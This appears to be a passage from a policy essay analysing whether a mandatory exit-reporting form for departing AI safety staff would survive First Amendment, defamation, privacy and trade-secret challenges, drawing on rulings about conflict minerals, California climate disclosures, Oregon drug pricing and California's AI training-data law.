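The conflict minerals rule shows that a court can strike down one required phrase while leaving most of a disclosure rule in place. In 2010, Congress told companies to trace certain minerals that might have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the reporting duty but ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the government could not make a company state that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court saw that label as a moral verdict on the company, and a box on an exit form marked "left over unsafe practices"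 would have the same defect.

The most useful recent ruling concerns California's climate laws. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found two other duties probably unconstitutional. The first, reporting emissions by suppliers and customers, depends on other people's data. The court thought the second, assessing climate-related financial risks, would force companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

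The ruling decides only what California may enforce while the case continues, and either side can still ask the full court to rehear the appeal (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). For now, the ruling favours asking a developer what it did over asking how dangerous those actions were.

Oregon's drug pricing law is the closest parallel to a rule requiring reasons. Drug makers that raise certain prices by 10 percent or more in a year must send the state a "narrative description and explanation" of the factors behind the increase. Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about this duty when the industry challenged the law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Koh's majority opinion treated the reports as commercial speech, because they contain economic information about products on the market, and upheld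 the law under intermediate scrutiny. Bea would have struck down the duty to explain, but he accepted the duties to report prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market.

That victory may not last, because the industry has asked the Supreme Court to review it. The justices have asked the federal government whether to take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) docket lists a brief from xAI, so at least one AI developer sees a stake in the outcome. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the challenge, argues that "disclosure" is another name for compelled speech and that requiring it can take a company's trade secrets without payment.

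A duty to give reasons has survived a First Amendment challenge elsewhere. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back shares, though the court later threw out the rule on other grounds.

Courts have ruled differently on social media disclosure laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act (Stempel, 2026). The judge compared X's moderation policies to the calorie counts at Burger King, which are facts even though the choice of menu is a matter of opinion. Many leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach applies.

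xAI's challenge to a California AI law is pending in the Ninth Circuit. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a district judge declined to block it. He reasoned that the law gives the public information for deciding whether to use a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). One appeals judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

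| What a form could require | Closest ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, team sizes and whether someone objected in writing | Companies' own emissions: enforceable for now | Best |
| An explanation of why the person left | Oregon's price explanations: upheld, but the Supreme Court may review them | Uncertain |
| A judgement on whether the objection was justified | Climate risk assessments: blocked for now | Poor |
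| A label that implies wrongdoing | Conflict minerals: struck down | Poor |

Part A stays in the first row, since a developer can report that Lind objected without conceding that she was right. Its link to commerce is weak because a resignation is not obviously information about a product, and without that link a court might apply strict scrutiny. Asking which model each objection concerned strengthens the link, at least for models on sale. Evidence that investors use the filings would also help, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that informing investors was a substantial interest. The question about contract terms is the hardest to connect to a product or an investment.

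It is legally safer for the regulator to publish Part B than to make a developer host a former employee's criticism on its own website. Koh distinguished reports to a government agency from messages that a company must itself deliver to the public, and cited an earlier suggestion by the Supreme Court that a state may publish such reports. The Supreme Court has also stopped Florida from forcing newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised. Part B is optional, so it doesn't compel anyone to speak.

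A legislature should also prepare for a court to strike down part of the law. In the Oregon case, the industry argued only against the required explanations, but the first judge struck down the entire reporting duty because the state asked too late to save the rest. The Ninth Circuit reversed him, but an exit law should still provide that if a court strikes down one question, the others remain in force. Lawmakers also need evidence for the law's justifications before they pass it. The Ninth Circuit rejected one of California's justifications, that companies were misleading the public about the climate, because the state had not shown that they routinely did so.

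### Defamation, privacy and trade secrets

Paul Reyes could sue for defamation over Part B, and Lind could sue over Part A. Truth is a defence, but defending a true statement in court is expensive. American brokerage firms already face this problem. When a broker leaves, the firm must file a Form U5, which includes the reason if the broker was dismissed, and brokers have sued over what their firms wrote. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave firms complete immunity for these statements, while some other states protect only those made in good faith. Good faith is the better standard for an exit form, because complete immunity would make developers more candid but would also let them smear someone without consequence.

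Privacy is easier to protect, because the form has no questions about health, family or misconduct. A developer that dismisses someone over a disputed allegation, as OpenAI did with Ryan Beiermeister, would report only that it ended the job. Departing employees could choose whether the published version includes their names. Leaving out a name gives limited protection in a team of 11, where a job title and a date will identify the person to most people in the field.

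Developers will probably cite trade secrecy more than any other ground for keeping answers from the public. Oregon does not publish information that drug makers claim as a trade secret unless the public interest requires it. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, and the industry puts the total at over 10,500 by December 2023. As of the 2025 ruling, the state had never published any of the information. Some of the claims were surely justified, but a regulator can't know how many without testing them.

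The model form limits what a developer can withhold. The regulator receives the full text, and the developer may ask to remove test results, unreleased features and anything that could help an attacker from the public version. It may not remove dates, whether anyone objected or whether it rejected the objection. For the rest, the form could follow Illinois's audit rules. As METR describes them, the developer publishes a redacted report and keeps the full one for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The Oregon case could change these limits too, because the drug industry has also asked the Supreme Court how far companies in heavily regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*.

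### Publishing only counts and dates

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by publishing only how many safety staff left each developer, when they left and how large each team was. Developers would have no wording to standardise. Publishing these figures would involve no accusations, reveal few secrets and come closest to the kind of reporting that the Ninth Circuit has allowed. When companies dismissed their auditors, the date of the dismissal predicted later trouble better than the company's account of it did.

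Totals also let an examiner look for missing filings. Suppose a developer had 60 safety staff in January, hired 12 during the year and had 55 in December. Seventeen people must have left the group. If the developer reported only 11 exits, the other six may have moved to product teams or lost the title that made them safety staff, and the examiner can ask the developer what happened to them.

However, readers can learn little about any one exit from counts, and small teams' totals vary by chance. A count would record Lind's exit as one departure in March, just as it would the exit of a colleague who moved abroad. Counts suit a legislature that has no money for examiners, because closed questions would probably produce the same stock denials as the plain rule if nobody checked the answers.

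A regulator that has examiners would do better to build the full form on the counts than to replace the form with them. It could publish the counts from the first day and keep the answers about objections private for the first two years. If the yearly check then showed that developers hid few disputes, the regulator could start publishing those answers. If the share of disputes they hid stayed above the tolerated level after two rewrites, it should keep the answers private and publish only the counts, so that readers would not mistake a false denial for an official finding.
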